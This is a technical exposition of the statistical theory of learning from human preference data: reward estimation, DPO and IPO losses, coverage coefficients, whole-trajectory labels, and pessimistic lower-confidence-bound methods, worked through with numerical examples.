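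The logarithm lets the bound handle large classes, since squaring the number of functions only doubles log 𝓝, but the bound is still uninformative for a neural reward model. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters is one of up to 2^(16 billion) functions. The logarithm of that number is about 11 billion, far more than the number of comparisons in any of the experiments described so far. Trained networks generalize much better than this count implies, and the bound does not account for the difference, so practical error bars for them require another method.

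### Rankings of more than two responses

Labellers often rank K responses at once. The usual model is Plackett–Luce, in which the labeller picks response a as the best with probability proportional to exp(r(x,a)), then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. When K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Zhu and colleagues compare two ways of estimating the weights from a ranking of K items. One maximizes the likelihood of the whole ranking. The other splits it into K(K−1)/2 pairs and treats them as separate comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Both estimates converge to the true weights, because under Plackett–Luce each pair taken alone follows the Bradley–Terry model.

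Splitting loses efficiency because the pairs are not independent. Three independent comparisons among A, B and C have eight possible outcomes, but a ranking has only six, because if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. The split estimate counts that third result as new evidence. Asymptotically, the full likelihood has the smaller variance. Its finite-sample error bound is larger, with an extra factor of K², but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose analysis. Their simulation supports that explanation. With three random features and 10 to 500 rankings, the full likelihood had the smaller error at K = 4, and its advantage was larger at K = 9. The dependence also makes error bars too narrow if they are computed as though the 36 pairs from a nine-way ranking were independent.

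### How the choice of loss changes the estimate

DPO can be analyzed with the same logistic regression. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) considers policies of the form π(a|x) ∝ exp(θ·φ(x,a)). The labels then follow a logistic regression on the same differences z_i, with weights β(θ* − θ_ref), where θ* and θ_ref are the weights of the optimal and reference policies. The relevant range is now that of DPO's implicit reward.

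Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, study a wider family of such methods. Let t be the policy's log-ratio log(π/μ) for the preferred response minus the same quantity for the rejected one, where μ is a base policy. Each method in the family minimizes the average of some loss of t. With μ = π_ref, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−βt)) gives DPO, and the squared loss (βt − 1)² gives identity preference optimization (IPO). Suppose the trained policy's average loss is within ε of the best possible. Under their assumptions, and leaving out constant factors, the average KL divergence from the benchmark policy π⋆ to the trained policy π is then at most

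√(C⋆ε/c) + e^R · C⋆ε/c.

The benchmark is the policy that minimizes the expected loss on every pair. For DPO under the Bradley–Terry model, it is the KL-regularized optimum for the true reward. C⋆ ≥ 1 limits how much larger the squared error can be on the benchmark's responses than on the data, R limits the size of t, and c is the curvature of the loss. Agarwal and colleagues assume that ε typically shrinks like 1/√n, so the leading term shrinks only like n^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as much data.

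For the logistic loss, c falls exponentially with R, for the same reason that γ does. For the squared loss, c doesn't depend on R, although the factor e^R in the second term remains. On a pair with a single label, the logistic loss keeps falling as t grows, so training can push the two probabilities apart indefinitely, whereas the squared loss is lowest at t = 1/β and rises beyond it.

But the squared loss suits a different model of choice, in which the probability of winning rises linearly with the reward gap. On labels from the Bradley–Terry model, its target is 2P − 1, where P is the probability that the first response wins. If A beats B by a reward gap of 2 and B beats C by 2, the targets are 0.76 for each of those pairs and 0.96 for A against C. No reward function can fit all three, because reward gaps add and the first two targets imply 1.52 for A against C. Agarwal and colleagues also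 prove a version of the bound for benchmarks that fit only approximately, in which the misfit adds to ε and so does not shrink with more data.

They tested both losses on summarizing Reddit posts by training T5 large, a 770-million-parameter language model, for 20,000 steps. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the summaries with those of the initial model. Quality peaked after about 2,000 steps with both losses, then collapsed with the logistic loss and stayed fairly stable with the squared loss. At the end of training with μ = π_ref, the logistic loss had an average t of about 73 and a measured curvature of 0.00066, compared with 4.7 and 2.0 for the squared loss. A uniform μ gave almost the same figures. Under the logistic loss, the model's probabilities for both the preferred and the rejected responses fell sharply, and the rejected ones fell faster.

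These results agree with the theory in direction, but the bound has no predictive value at this scale, because e^73 is about 10³². The curvature figure also partly duplicates the drift in t, since a large t flattens the logistic curve regardless of why t is large. The comparison used β = 0.1 for the logistic loss, the best of three values, and β = 0.5 for the squared loss, which was not sensitive to the choice. A smaller β allows larger departures from the reference policy. The instructions to Gemini described a rater who prefers very short summaries, so some of the difference in scores may reflect length.

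## Measuring how well the data covers a policy

The previous section bounds the average error over responses from the source of the data. The average error under a new policy can be much larger, and a coverage coefficient, which many papers call a concentrability coefficient, bounds how much larger it can be.

### From error on the data to error under a new policy

Let e(a) = r̂(a) − r(a) be the error in a response's estimated reward. Let w(a) = π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) be its density ratio, the factor by which the policy π changes its probability. Averaging over responses from π is the same as averaging over responses from π_ref with weights w, so

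E_π[|e|] = E_ref[w·|e|].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-squares:

E_ref[w·|e|] ≤ √(E_ref[w²]) · √(E_ref[e²]).

In E_ref[w²], one factor of w converts the average into an average under π, which leaves E_π[w]. This is C^π, the average density ratio under π. With ε for the root-mean-square error under π_ref, the result is the change-of-measure inequality:

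E_π[|e|] ≤ √(C^π) · ε.

In the three-response example, the estimates for A and B were almost exact and the estimate for C was 0.45 too high. Since π_ref produces C once in 1,000 responses, ε is 0.45·√0.001, or about 0.014. A policy that always answers C has a density ratio of 1/0.001 = 1,000, so the inequality bounds its average error by √1,000 × 0.014 = 0.45, which equals the actual error. A policy that always answers B has a ratio of 1/0.1 = 10, so the bound is 0.045, although the actual error is close to zero. The inequality is an equality when |e| is proportional to w, so the bound covers the worst case, in which the errors are largest on the responses whose probability the policy has raised most relative to π_ref. If the policy produces a response that π_ref never produces, C^π is infinite.

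Comparisons determine only reward differences, so the learner knows e only up to a constant for each prompt. Let Δ be the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference between two responses from π_ref. Then Δ² is twice the variance of e under π_ref, and applying Cauchy–Schwarz to w − 1 instead of w gives

|E_π[e] − E_ref[e]| ≤ √(C^π − 1) · Δ/√2.

The left side is the error in the learner's estimate of how much better π is than the reference policy. The right side is zero when the two policies are the same. C^π − 1 is the average of (w − 1)² under π_ref. Huang and colleagues define the χ² divergence as half this average, so C^π = 1 + 2·D_χ²(π‖π_ref), and penalizing the χ² divergence penalizes poor coverage.

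### Four coefficients, from strictest to loosest

The strictest common requirement bounds C_∞^π, the largest value of the density ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over all prompts and responses. Best-of-n sampling from π_ref satisfies C_∞^π ≤ n, because a response is at most n times as likely to appear among n draws as in a single draw.

The average ratio C^π never exceeds the largest ratio and can be far smaller. Suppose a policy answers A 89% of the time, B 10% and C 1%, and it answers C ten times as often as the reference policy does. Its largest ratio is then 10, but its average ratio is only 1.08 because it rarely answers C.

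Feature coverage applies to linear rewards r(x,a) = θ·φ(x,a). It is

C_lin = ‖E_π[φ] − E_ref[φ]‖_(Σ_D⁻¹),

where Σ_D is again the covariance of the feature differences in the data. It measures how far the policy moves the average features, and it counts a move as large if few comparisons vary the features in that direction. Two policies with the same average features have the same C_lin even if they have no response in common.

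The loosest of the four comes from Zhan and colleagues and works for any reward class 𝓡. For a candidate reward r′ in the class, let e′ = r − r′. The coefficient is

C_r = the largest value over r′ in 𝓡 of (E_π[e′] − E_ref[e′]) / √(E[(e′(a) − e′(b))²]),

or zero if that value is negative. The denominator is the candidate's error on pairs of responses from the data, and the numerator is the amount by which the candidate undervalues π relative to the reference. A large C_r means that some reward in the class agrees closely with the true one on the data and still badly undervalues the policy.

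C_lin and C_r multiply the error directly, so they correspond to the square roots of density ratios. If both compared responses come from π_ref and the data is large enough for Σ_D to settle, then for linear rewards

C_r² ≤ C_lin² ≤ (C^π − 1)/2 < C^π ≤ C_∞^π.

Zhan and colleagues prove a version of the inequality between C_r and C_lin in which both use averages over the dataset. Applying the inequality for reward differences to errors that are linear in the features gives the step from C_lin to C^π. For any reward class, linear or not, C_r is at most √(C_∞^π).

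*Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) defines its coverage coefficient with average absolute errors in both the numerator and the denominator. This coefficient can be as large as the density ratio, up to a factor of two, whereas C_r grows only with the square root of that ratio. For the policy that always answers C, with no restriction on the reward class, this coefficient is 500 and C_r is about 22. Both appear in error bounds that shrink like 1/√n, so the guarantee with average absolute errors can require about 500 times as many comparisons to reach the same bound.

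### Why an unsampled response can be well covered

Suppose each answer has two features, correctness and politeness, and each is 0 or 1. The reference policy produces answers that are only correct, only polite, or neither, each a third of the time. A policy that always gives correct and polite answers has an infinite density ratio, because the reference policy never produces such answers. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two features, C_lin for this policy is 2, so the error in its estimated advantage over the reference is at most twice the root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. C_lin is finite because the value of each feature can be estimated separately from the data, and the linear model adds them.

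This assumes that the values add. Suppose the learner also allows an interaction, so that politeness can be worth more or less when the answer is correct. Then a candidate reward can match the true one on every sampled answer yet be wrong by any amount on the answer that combines both features, so C_r is infinite. Enlarging the class makes it more likely to contain the true reward, but it also weakens coverage. If the learner leaves out an interaction that exists, C_lin is still 2, but the guarantee no longer applies because the class does not contain the true reward.

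For a neural reward model nobody can calculate C_r, because its definition contains the true reward and a maximum over every network in the class. It can explain why a reward model might generalize to responses that its data lacks, but it can't certify that a particular model does. A developer can estimate C^π by sampling responses from the policy and comparing their probabilities under the two models. The estimate is unreliable when a few very rare responses with enormous ratios account for most of the average. (A later section reports density ratios from real training runs.)

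### Covering one policy or every policy

The same example shows the difference between covering one policy and covering all of them.

| Policy | Largest ratio | Average ratio C^π | Error multiplier √(C^π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 55% A and 45% B (best with a KL penalty of β = 0.1) | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Always B | 10 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Always C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 |

Single-policy coverage requires a small coefficient only for the comparator policy. If the comparator always answers B, that coefficient is 10. All-policy coverage requires a small coefficient for every policy the learner could output. The largest coefficient here is 1,000, for the policy that always answers C.

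A greedy learner's guarantee needs all-policy coverage. The earlier bound on its gap contains two estimation errors, one averaged over the comparator's responses and the other over the learned policy's. Single-policy coverage controls only the first. The learned policy could be any policy in the class, and the greedy learner favours responses with overestimated rewards, so the bound must hold even if the learner picks the worst-covered policy.

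Ignoring logarithms and constants, Huang and colleagues show that C^π/g² comparisons are enough for their pessimistic method to come within g of the comparator, whereas the number greedy methods need grows with the largest C^π in the class. The difference is a hundredfold in this example and far greater for a language model, because a policy that always gives one 100-token answer can have a ratio of about 10³⁰.

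Every algorithm's worst-case performance depends on how well the data covers the comparator. Zhan and colleagues prove that, for any C > 1 and a large enough number of comparisons n, every learner has an expected gap of order √((C − 1)/n) on some problem where the comparator's largest density ratio is at most C. The result holds for tasks of any length, including a single step. With C = 10 and 10,000 comparisons, the gap is about 0.03, up to a constant factor. If no reward function explains the preferences, covering a single policy is not enough, and the data must cover pairs of policies.

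Guarantees that authors call single-policy can include other coverage terms. Wang and Zhou prove that their algorithm competes with any comparator the data covers, but their bound also depends on how well the data covers the policies that the algorithm passes through during optimization. The assumptions do not ensure that this term is small. The term comes from errors in a learned model of how the environment responds to actions, so it disappears for a language model, where adding a token leads to a known next state.

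### How coverage shrinks with length

The density ratio of a response is the product of its token ratios. Suppose that at each of 100 positions the reference policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability, and a new policy picks one of them 60% of the time. The token ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and their average under the new policy is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04. Over the whole response,

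C^π = 1.04¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50, and C_∞^π = 1.2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 83 million.

At 500 positions the average ratio is also in the hundreds of millions, although the policy has changed only slightly at each position. Jiang and Xie point out that the product of the per-step ratios stays moderate if each ratio differs from 1 by at most a constant multiple of 1/H, where H is the number of steps. This condition restricts the learner to policies very close to the one that produced the data.

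Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon, and they give an example where it seems unnecessary. A task has one state and two actions, and the data policy picks actions at random. A policy that always takes the same action has a ratio of 2 at each step and 2^H for the whole sequence, which is about 10³⁰ with 100 steps. But if the data includes a reward after every action, a moderate dataset is enough to evaluate any policy, because the learner only has to estimate the average reward of each action.

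The relevant measure is then per-step coverage, C_sa. It is the largest value, over all steps, states and actions, of the probability that π reaches the state and takes the action at that step, divided by the same probability under the data policy. In the one-state task, C_sa is 2 at any length. Per-step coverage helps when many action sequences pass through the same states. In the usual formulation for language models, the state is the text so far, so different texts never lead to the same state. The state and action at the final token make up the whole response, so C_sa is at least as large as the density ratio of the whole response. Per-step coverage can help with text only if the theory groups different texts into shared states, or if the reward class lets data on one text inform reward estimates for another.

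### When a label on the whole trajectory is enough

In RLHF a labeller usually judges a complete answer, which in a many-step task corresponds to a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Zhan and colleagues prove that per-step coverage does not guarantee learning from such labels. A two-step version of their construction shows why. The actions are L and R, and the data contains only the trajectories LR and RL, each half the time. One candidate reward gives a point for every L and another gives a point for every R. Both assign a total of 1 to both trajectories, so in every comparison the labeller is equally likely to prefer either one. The best policy plays LL under the first candidate and RR under the second, for a total of 2. The per-step coefficient is 2, yet for one of the candidates any learner's policy scores at least 1 below the best policy on average,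 however many comparisons the learner has.

The construction relies on data in which the two choices always differ. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, assume instead that the data comes from a policy whose choice at each step depends only on the current state. If such a policy chooses L and R with equal probability, it produces LL and RR a quarter of the time each, and comparisons with LR show which action is better. Under this assumption they use an inequality like the one at the start of this section. If μ is the data policy and g is the error in the estimated reward of a single step, then

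(E_π[Σ g])² ≤ H · C_sa · E_μ[(Σ g)²],

where the sums run over the H steps. For 100 steps and a per-step coefficient of 2, the multiplier is 200, where the density ratio of the whole trajectory could be 10³⁰.

Ren and Xie's main result covers the setting where rewards add up over steps and each trajectory has a single noisy label for its total reward. Their algorithm fits per-step rewards to these labels and estimates the values of policies pessimistically. Its gap to the comparator is of order H²·√(C_sa/n), up to logarithms, where C_sa is the comparator's per-step coefficient. This bound requires that the reward class contain the true reward and that the class of value functions be nearly closed under the algorithm's updates. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on H²/√n in general, even when C_sa is at most 2 and the environment is deterministic.

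A rough calculation shows where the H² comes from. Totals range from 0 to H, so the noise in a label can be of order H, and the learner can estimate the advantage of one action over another at a given step only to within about H/√n. Errors of that size at all H steps add up to H²/√n, so the learner needs about H⁴/g² trajectories to reach a gap of g. An earlier lower bound for data that records every step's reward is H³/g². At 100 steps, whole-trajectory labels therefore raise this minimum a hundredfold, though it still grows polynomially rather than exponentially with H.

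For Bradley–Terry comparisons of trajectories, Ren and Xie prove a bound with the same leading dependence on H and C_sa, multiplied by constants that describe how the choice model behaves over total rewards from 0 to H. They treat these constants as fixed, but the range of total rewards grows with H, so the constants may grow exponentially with H.

The results are much worse when the total is not a sum. Suppose a trajectory earns 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, as with a proof that one false step invalidates. Ren and Xie show that on some tasks with C_sa at most 2 the expected gap of any offline learner is at least

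¼ · (1 − n · 2^(1−H)).

Getting the gap below 1/8 takes more than 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is about 260,000 for H = 20 steps and 280 trillion for H = 50. The task works like a combination lock, in that nearly every trajectory in the data fails and the label does not show which step was wrong.

Ren and Xie prove a guarantee that is polynomial in H for some ways of combining step rewards that fall between these cases. The learner must know how the rewards are combined, and two different sets of step rewards must lead to clearly different labels and value estimates. The all-or-nothing rule violates the condition on labels. For example, two locks with opposite combinations differ at every step, but their labels differ on only 2 in 2^H random trajectories.

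Ren and Xie connect the all-or-nothing rule with training language models on mathematical reasoning. The exponential bound is a worst case in which the data policy succeeds about half the time at each step. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time succeeds on about 36% of its attempts, and a policy that always succeeds has a density ratio of only about 2.8 relative to that model. Whole-trajectory labels are then informative because the data covers complete successful trajectories.

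## Optimizing a lower confidence bound on the reward

A greedy learner needs data that covers every policy it might output. To escape that requirement, a pessimistic learner lowers each estimate by at least as much as the estimate could plausibly be too high, and then optimizes the lowered reward. The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate the reward r̂(a) of each response from the data.
2. Compute a width b(a) for each response, large enough that with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality |r̂(a) − r(a)| ≤ b(a) holds for all prompts and responses at once.
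3. Subtract the width to get the lower confidence bound (LCB), r̲(a) = r̂(a) − b(a).
4. Return the policy π̂ with the highest average r̲.

Without a KL penalty, step 4 means answering each prompt with the response that has the highest lower bound.

In the three-response example, where the label noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of N labels misses the true reward by more than b with probability at most 2·exp(−N·b²/2). With S prompts and A responses to each, there are SA estimates, and a width of √(2·log(2SA/δ)/N) keeps the total chance of any miss below δ. A slightly more cautious choice puts 4 in place of 2:

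b(a) = √(4·log(2SA/δ)/N(a)),

where N(a) is the number of labels on response a. For one prompt, three responses and δ = 0.1, this is 4.05/√N(a), or about four standard errors.

| Response | Labels | Estimated reward | Width | Lower bound | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,990 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.7 |
| C | 10 | 0.75 | 1.28 | −0.53 | 0.3 |

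The learner chooses B, which is the best response, whereas the greedy learner chose C. For the learner to choose C, C's ten readings would have to average about 1.85. That is 4.9 standard errors above its true reward and happens in about one in two million datasets.

Rashidinejad and colleagues use the same rule for rewards between 0 and 1, with width √(log(2A/δ)/(2N(a))) for a single prompt. They give a response with no labels an estimate of 0 and a width of 1, so its lower bound is −1, which is below any possible reward.

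### Why the loss depends only on the comparator's width

Suppose the widths hold, as they do with probability at least 1 − δ. Write J̲(π) for the average of r̲ under a policy π. For any comparator π,

J(π) − J(π̂) = [J(π) − J̲(π)] + [J̲(π) − J̲(π̂)] + [J̲(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The difference J̲(π̂) − J(π̂) is at most zero because the lowered reward never exceeds the true one. The difference J̲(π) − J̲(π̂) is at most zero because π̂ maximizes J̲. That leaves J(π) − J̲(π), which is the average under π of r − r̂ + b. Since r − r̂ is at most b,

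J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2·E_π[b].

The guarantee depends only on the widths of the responses that the comparator uses. The ten labels on C have no effect on the guarantee against the policy that always answers B. Adding a million other responses with ten labels each would affect it only through the logarithm in the width. Going from three responses to a million raises log(2SA/δ) from 4.1 to 16.8, which doubles the widths.

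With these widths, the earlier bound for a greedy learner becomes

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π[b] + E_π̂[b],

which still contains the widths of whatever responses the learner chose. Against the policy that always answers B, the greedy bound is 0.13 + 1.28 = 1.41, which is useless when rewards lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The pessimistic bound is 0.26. The actual losses are 0.4 and 0. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) states the two guarantees side by side for learned rewards, and they differ in the same way: the greedy bound contains an all-policy coverage coefficient, while the pessimistic one contains only the optimal policy's.

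For responses outside the comparator, the proof requires only that r̲ not exceed r. A width that is far too large on a poorly covered response of this kind therefore does not loosen the bound, while the same excess on the comparator's responses counts in full.

The inequality holds for every comparator at once, so the learner doesn't need to know which one to aim for. Jiang and Xie point out that the guarantee therefore stays useful when the best response has a very wide interval, because a good response with a narrow interval can serve as the comparator. If C's true reward were 0.95, the bound against C would be 2.56, which is too large to be useful, but the learner's reward would still be guaranteed to be within 0.26 of B's. The learner would choose B, whose true reward is 0.25 lower than C's. If the estimates equalled the true rewards, it would switch to C only after about 210,000 labels,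 with about 210 of them on C.

To turn the widths into a rate, let the comparator always give one response that makes up a fraction 1/C of the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that once n is at least 8C·log(1/δ), this response almost certainly has at least half the labels it should get on average. Their width then gives a loss of at most

2·√(C·log(2A/δ)/n),

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For C of 2 or more, no algorithm can improve on the order √(C/n) in the worst case.

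### Optimism with the sign reversed

Online learners, which collect their own data, have long added the confidence width to the estimate instead of subtracting it, and tried the response with the highest upper bound. In the example that response is C, with an upper bound of 2.03. New labels would soon show an online learner that C is poor, but an offline learner receives none, so the mistake would stay in the final policy.

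Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, flipped the sign of the bonus used in online reinforcement learning to make it a penalty. They credit Yu and colleagues, Kidambi and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues with pessimistic methods that had already worked in experiments in 2020. They added a general condition under which pessimism provably works, and a proof that it is close to optimal for one class of many-step problems.

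They split the greedy learner's loss into the two errors in the greedy bound above. They call the error on the optimal policy's responses intrinsic uncertainty, because the data may contain little information about those responses. They call the error on the learned policy's responses spurious correlation, because the learner picks its policy using the same data that produced the errors. This second error is the winner's curse again, and subtracting a valid width removes it from the bound.

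Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, handles tasks with many steps by working backwards from the last one. At each step it does the following:

- It estimates the immediate reward plus the lowered value of the state that follows.
- It subtracts a width and cuts the result to the range of possible values.
- It picks the best action in each state.

The loss is at most twice the sum of the widths along the optimal policy's trajectory. The theorem needs no coverage assumption because poor coverage makes the widths large. It also allows the policy that collects the data to change during collection, provided that the rewards and transitions come from the real environment. This suits preference data gathered in rounds from successive models.

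### How wide the width should be

If the width is c/√N(a), the learner in the three-response example chooses B for any c between about 0.18 and 9.5. For smaller c it chooses C, like the greedy learner, and for larger c it chooses A, which has the most labels. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe the same pattern in general. The algorithm becomes greedy as c shrinks to zero, and as c grows without limit it picks the most frequent response in the data, which is a simple form of imitation.

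Imitation is the better choice when the data comes from an expert. If the best response makes up two thirds of the data, picking the most frequent response has an expected loss below 0.00001 after 200 labels, and the loss keeps falling exponentially as labels are added. A pessimistic learner's loss falls exponentially only if c grows quickly with n, and the learner then does badly on data where the best response is less common. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that with a single prompt no setting of c is optimal in both cases.

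With two or more prompts, one setting is enough. The pessimistic learner's expected loss is then at most of order

√(S(C − 1)/n) + S/n,

up to logarithms, where C now bounds how much rarer the best responses are in the data than under the optimal policy. When C is close to 1, the slower 1/√n term nearly vanishes and the rate approaches 1/n. However, the width in that proof has a constant of 2,000 where the example has 4. In the example, that constant would make c about 90, and the learner would choose A.

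A width that also allows for a wrong reward model is hard to set. *Pointwise or Pairwise* gives an error bound that allows for this, but the bound includes the average squared approximation error, which the learner does not know. The learner can always substitute the worst-case value, which is 4 if rewards and estimates are at most 1 in absolute value. The squared-error bound then exceeds 8, although no squared error can be larger than 4. A width that large would never distinguish one response from another.

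### Pessimistic maximum likelihood for linear rewards

Counting labels per response fails for language models, because most prompts appear once and N(a) is then 0 or 1. Zhu and colleagues get their widths from features instead, with linear rewards and Bradley–Terry comparisons. Their bound on the estimated weights, from the earlier section on reward estimation, has the form ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_M ≤ f, with M = Σ_D + λI and

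f = C₀·√( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ).

The weight vectors θ that satisfy ‖θ̂ − θ‖_M ≤ f form an ellipsoid around θ̂. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions along which more of the compared responses differ. It contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ, so it is a confidence set.

The algorithm, which they call pessimistic MLE (maximum-likelihood estimation), values each policy by the worst weights in the ellipsoid. Let m_π = E_π[φ] − v be the policy's average features after subtracting a reference vector v. Then

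J̲(π) = min θ·m_π = θ̂·m_π − f·‖m_π‖_(M⁻¹),

where the minimum is over the ellipsoid. To see why, write θ = θ̂ + u, where ‖u‖_M is at most f. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, u·m_π cannot fall below −f·‖m_π‖_(M⁻¹), and it reaches that value when u points along −M⁻¹m_π. Zhu and colleagues also limit the length of θ to B. The formula ignores this limit, which can only make the value lower, so it remains a valid lower bound.

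The argument with three brackets applies unchanged and gives, for any comparator,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2f·‖m_π‖_(M⁻¹).

Zhu and colleagues' theorem omits the factor of 2, but their proof contains it. If v is the reference policy's average feature vector and λ is zero, ‖m_π‖_(M⁻¹) is the feature coverage C_lin from the previous section. For fixed coverage, the bound on the loss falls like √(d/n) and doesn't involve the number of possible responses.

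This penalty depends on the policy's average features, whereas Jin and colleagues' penalty adds up a separate width for every action. The difference can be large. Suppose a policy raises some feature by one on half the prompts and lowers it by one on the other half. An error in that feature's weight cancels in the average, so pessimistic MLE adds no penalty for it, while separate widths would penalize both halves. However, pessimistic MLE is harder to optimize because the best response to one prompt depends on the responses to all the others.

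The method retains the factor 1/γ, which grows exponentially with the reward range, and it requires a value for the unspecified constant C₀. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that does not vanish with more data, so neural reward models need a different kind of confidence set.

### Four responses that defeat the greedy learner

Zhu and colleagues prove that pessimism can make a real difference, using an example with one prompt, four responses and three features. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and v is zero.

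| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons | Coverage factor ‖φ‖_(Σ_D⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with a₂ | about √n |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with a₁, 1 with a₃ | √n |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 with a₂ | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none | about 1 |

(No response uses the third feature, so the factors leave it out.)

The comparisons of a₁ with a₂ provide information only about the second weight. The first weight determines whether a₁ and a₂ are better or worse than a₃ and a₄, and its estimate depends on the single comparison of a₂ with a₃. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a₂ wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or about 27%, although its reward is lower by 1. If a₂ wins, the likelihood keeps rising with the first weight, so the estimate is positive and as large as the limit B allows. The greedy learner then chooses a₁ or a₂ and loses at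 least 1 relative to a₄.

Its expected loss is therefore about 0.27 or more at any n. Zhu and colleagues claim only that the loss is at least 0.1, and their proof covers n above 500. At small n, the limit B can keep the first weight from turning positive, but only when a₁ has beaten a₂ almost every time. The chance of that is never much above 2%, so the 0.1 bound holds for every n above 1.

The greedy learner fails because the data contains only one comparison of a₂ with a₃, however large n becomes. In effect, the sampling distribution changes with n and gives that pair a probability of 1/n. If the pair made up a fixed 1% of the comparisons instead, the probability that a₂ wins most of them would be about 3% at n = 1,000 and less than 1 in 100,000 at n = 10,000, and the greedy learner's loss would vanish as n grows. The theorem therefore shows that for every dataset size there is some data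 source on which a greedy learner fails, but not that it keeps failing on a fixed source as the dataset grows.

For the pessimistic learner, let f = c/√n. The width of a₄ is about c/√n, while the widths of a₁ and a₂ stay near c at every n. The limit B = 2 and the requirement that the weights sum to zero keep the estimates for a₁ and a₂ below 1.64. If c is above 1.64, both have negative lower bounds, so the learner prefers a₃, whose lower bound is exactly 0, and loses at most 0.1. Once the estimate of the second weight exceeds c/√n, typically when n passes 100c², the learner chooses a₄ and loses nothing.

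With c = 4, the learner switches to a₄ at about 1,600 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues' general formula, with λ = 0, C₀ = 1, δ = 0.1 and the γ from their proof, gives a c of about 660, and the learner would stay with a₃ until n reached about 44 million.

The pessimistic learner's success also depends on the choice v = 0, which treats the reward of a₃ as known. Zhu and colleagues' rule of thumb would instead set v to the features of a₂ here. The width of a₂ would then be 0, and the widths of a₃ and a₄ would be at least c. With c = 4, the pessimistic learner would choose a₁ or a₂ at every n and lose at least 1. Setting v to the average features of the data would have much the same effect. The theorem would still hold, because a₄'s coverage factor would become about √n, making the guarantee against a₄ empty. The data don't determine which pair of responses is better, and v = 0 happens to favour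 the right pair.

This makes the four-response problem weaker evidence for pessimism than the theorem suggests. Greedy learners can also do well under other assumptions. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves an offline guarantee for a greedy policy, where the guarantee depends on how well the data covers pairs of policies. The paper also notes that pessimism usually requires more computation.

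When labels measure rewards directly, the case for pessimism needs no baseline. In an example from Rashidinejad and colleagues, the best response always earns 0.5, and every other response earns 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. Suppose 480 of 500 labels are for the best response and 20 other responses have one label each. The chance that at least one of those 20 labels is 1 is above 99%, and a greedy learner then picks that response and loses 0.25 in expected reward. With Rashidinejad and colleagues' confidence width and δ = 1/500, the lower bound for that response is about −1.2, compared with 0.4 for the best one, so the pessimistic learner chooses correctly.

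## Why the guarantee reaches only policies the data covers

Because the bound J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2·E_π[b] holds for every comparator π at once, the pessimistic learner's true reward is, with high probability, at least

the largest value of J(π) − 2·E_π[b] over all policies π.

A policy gives a high floor only if it earns a high reward and its responses have small widths. In the three-response example, always answering B gives the best floor, 0.70 − 0.26 = 0.44. Once the learner has the labels, it can compute a higher floor, the lower bound of the policy it chose. This floor is 0.57, which is above the reference policy's average reward of 0.52.

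The reference policy can also serve as the comparator. Suppose the learner uses pessimistic MLE with the reference policy's average features as the baseline v. The reference policy's advantage over itself is zero and carries no penalty, so the learned policy must have a lowered advantage of at least zero. If the linear reward and the Bradley–Terry model are correct, the learned policy is no worse than the reference with probability at least 1 − δ, however few comparisons there are. This guarantee is weak when the reference policy is poor. In the four-response problem, a reference policy that produced a₁ and a₂ equally often would have an expected reward of −0.95, while a₄ has a reward of 0.1.

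### An excellent response with ten labels

If C's true reward is 1.0 instead of 0.3, the pessimistic learner still chooses B, as it did in the variant where C's reward was 0.95, and now it loses 0.3. It would choose C only if C's ten labels averaged above 1.85, which happens about 4 times in 1,000.

In the new example, a greedy learner would choose C about 83% of the time and lose 0.05 on average. In the original example, where C is worth 0.3, it chooses C about 10% of the time and loses 0.04 on average. Pessimism loses almost nothing in the original example but 0.3 in the new one, which is much more than the greedy learner loses in either. But pessimism's advantage grows with the number of rare responses, because a greedy learner becomes almost certain to overrate one of them.

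### Two worlds with the same data

Ten labels on C provide weak evidence, but the labels provide none about a response D that the reference policy never produces. Suppose D is worth 0 in one world and 1 in another, while A and B are worth the same in both. The labels then have the same distribution in both worlds, so a learner that answers D with probability q, and B otherwise, must use the same q in both. Its gap is 0.7q in the world where D is worth 0 and 0.3(1 − q) in the world where D is worth 1. The larger of the two gaps is smallest at q = 0.3, where both are 0.21. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller gap in both worlds, even with unlimited labels.

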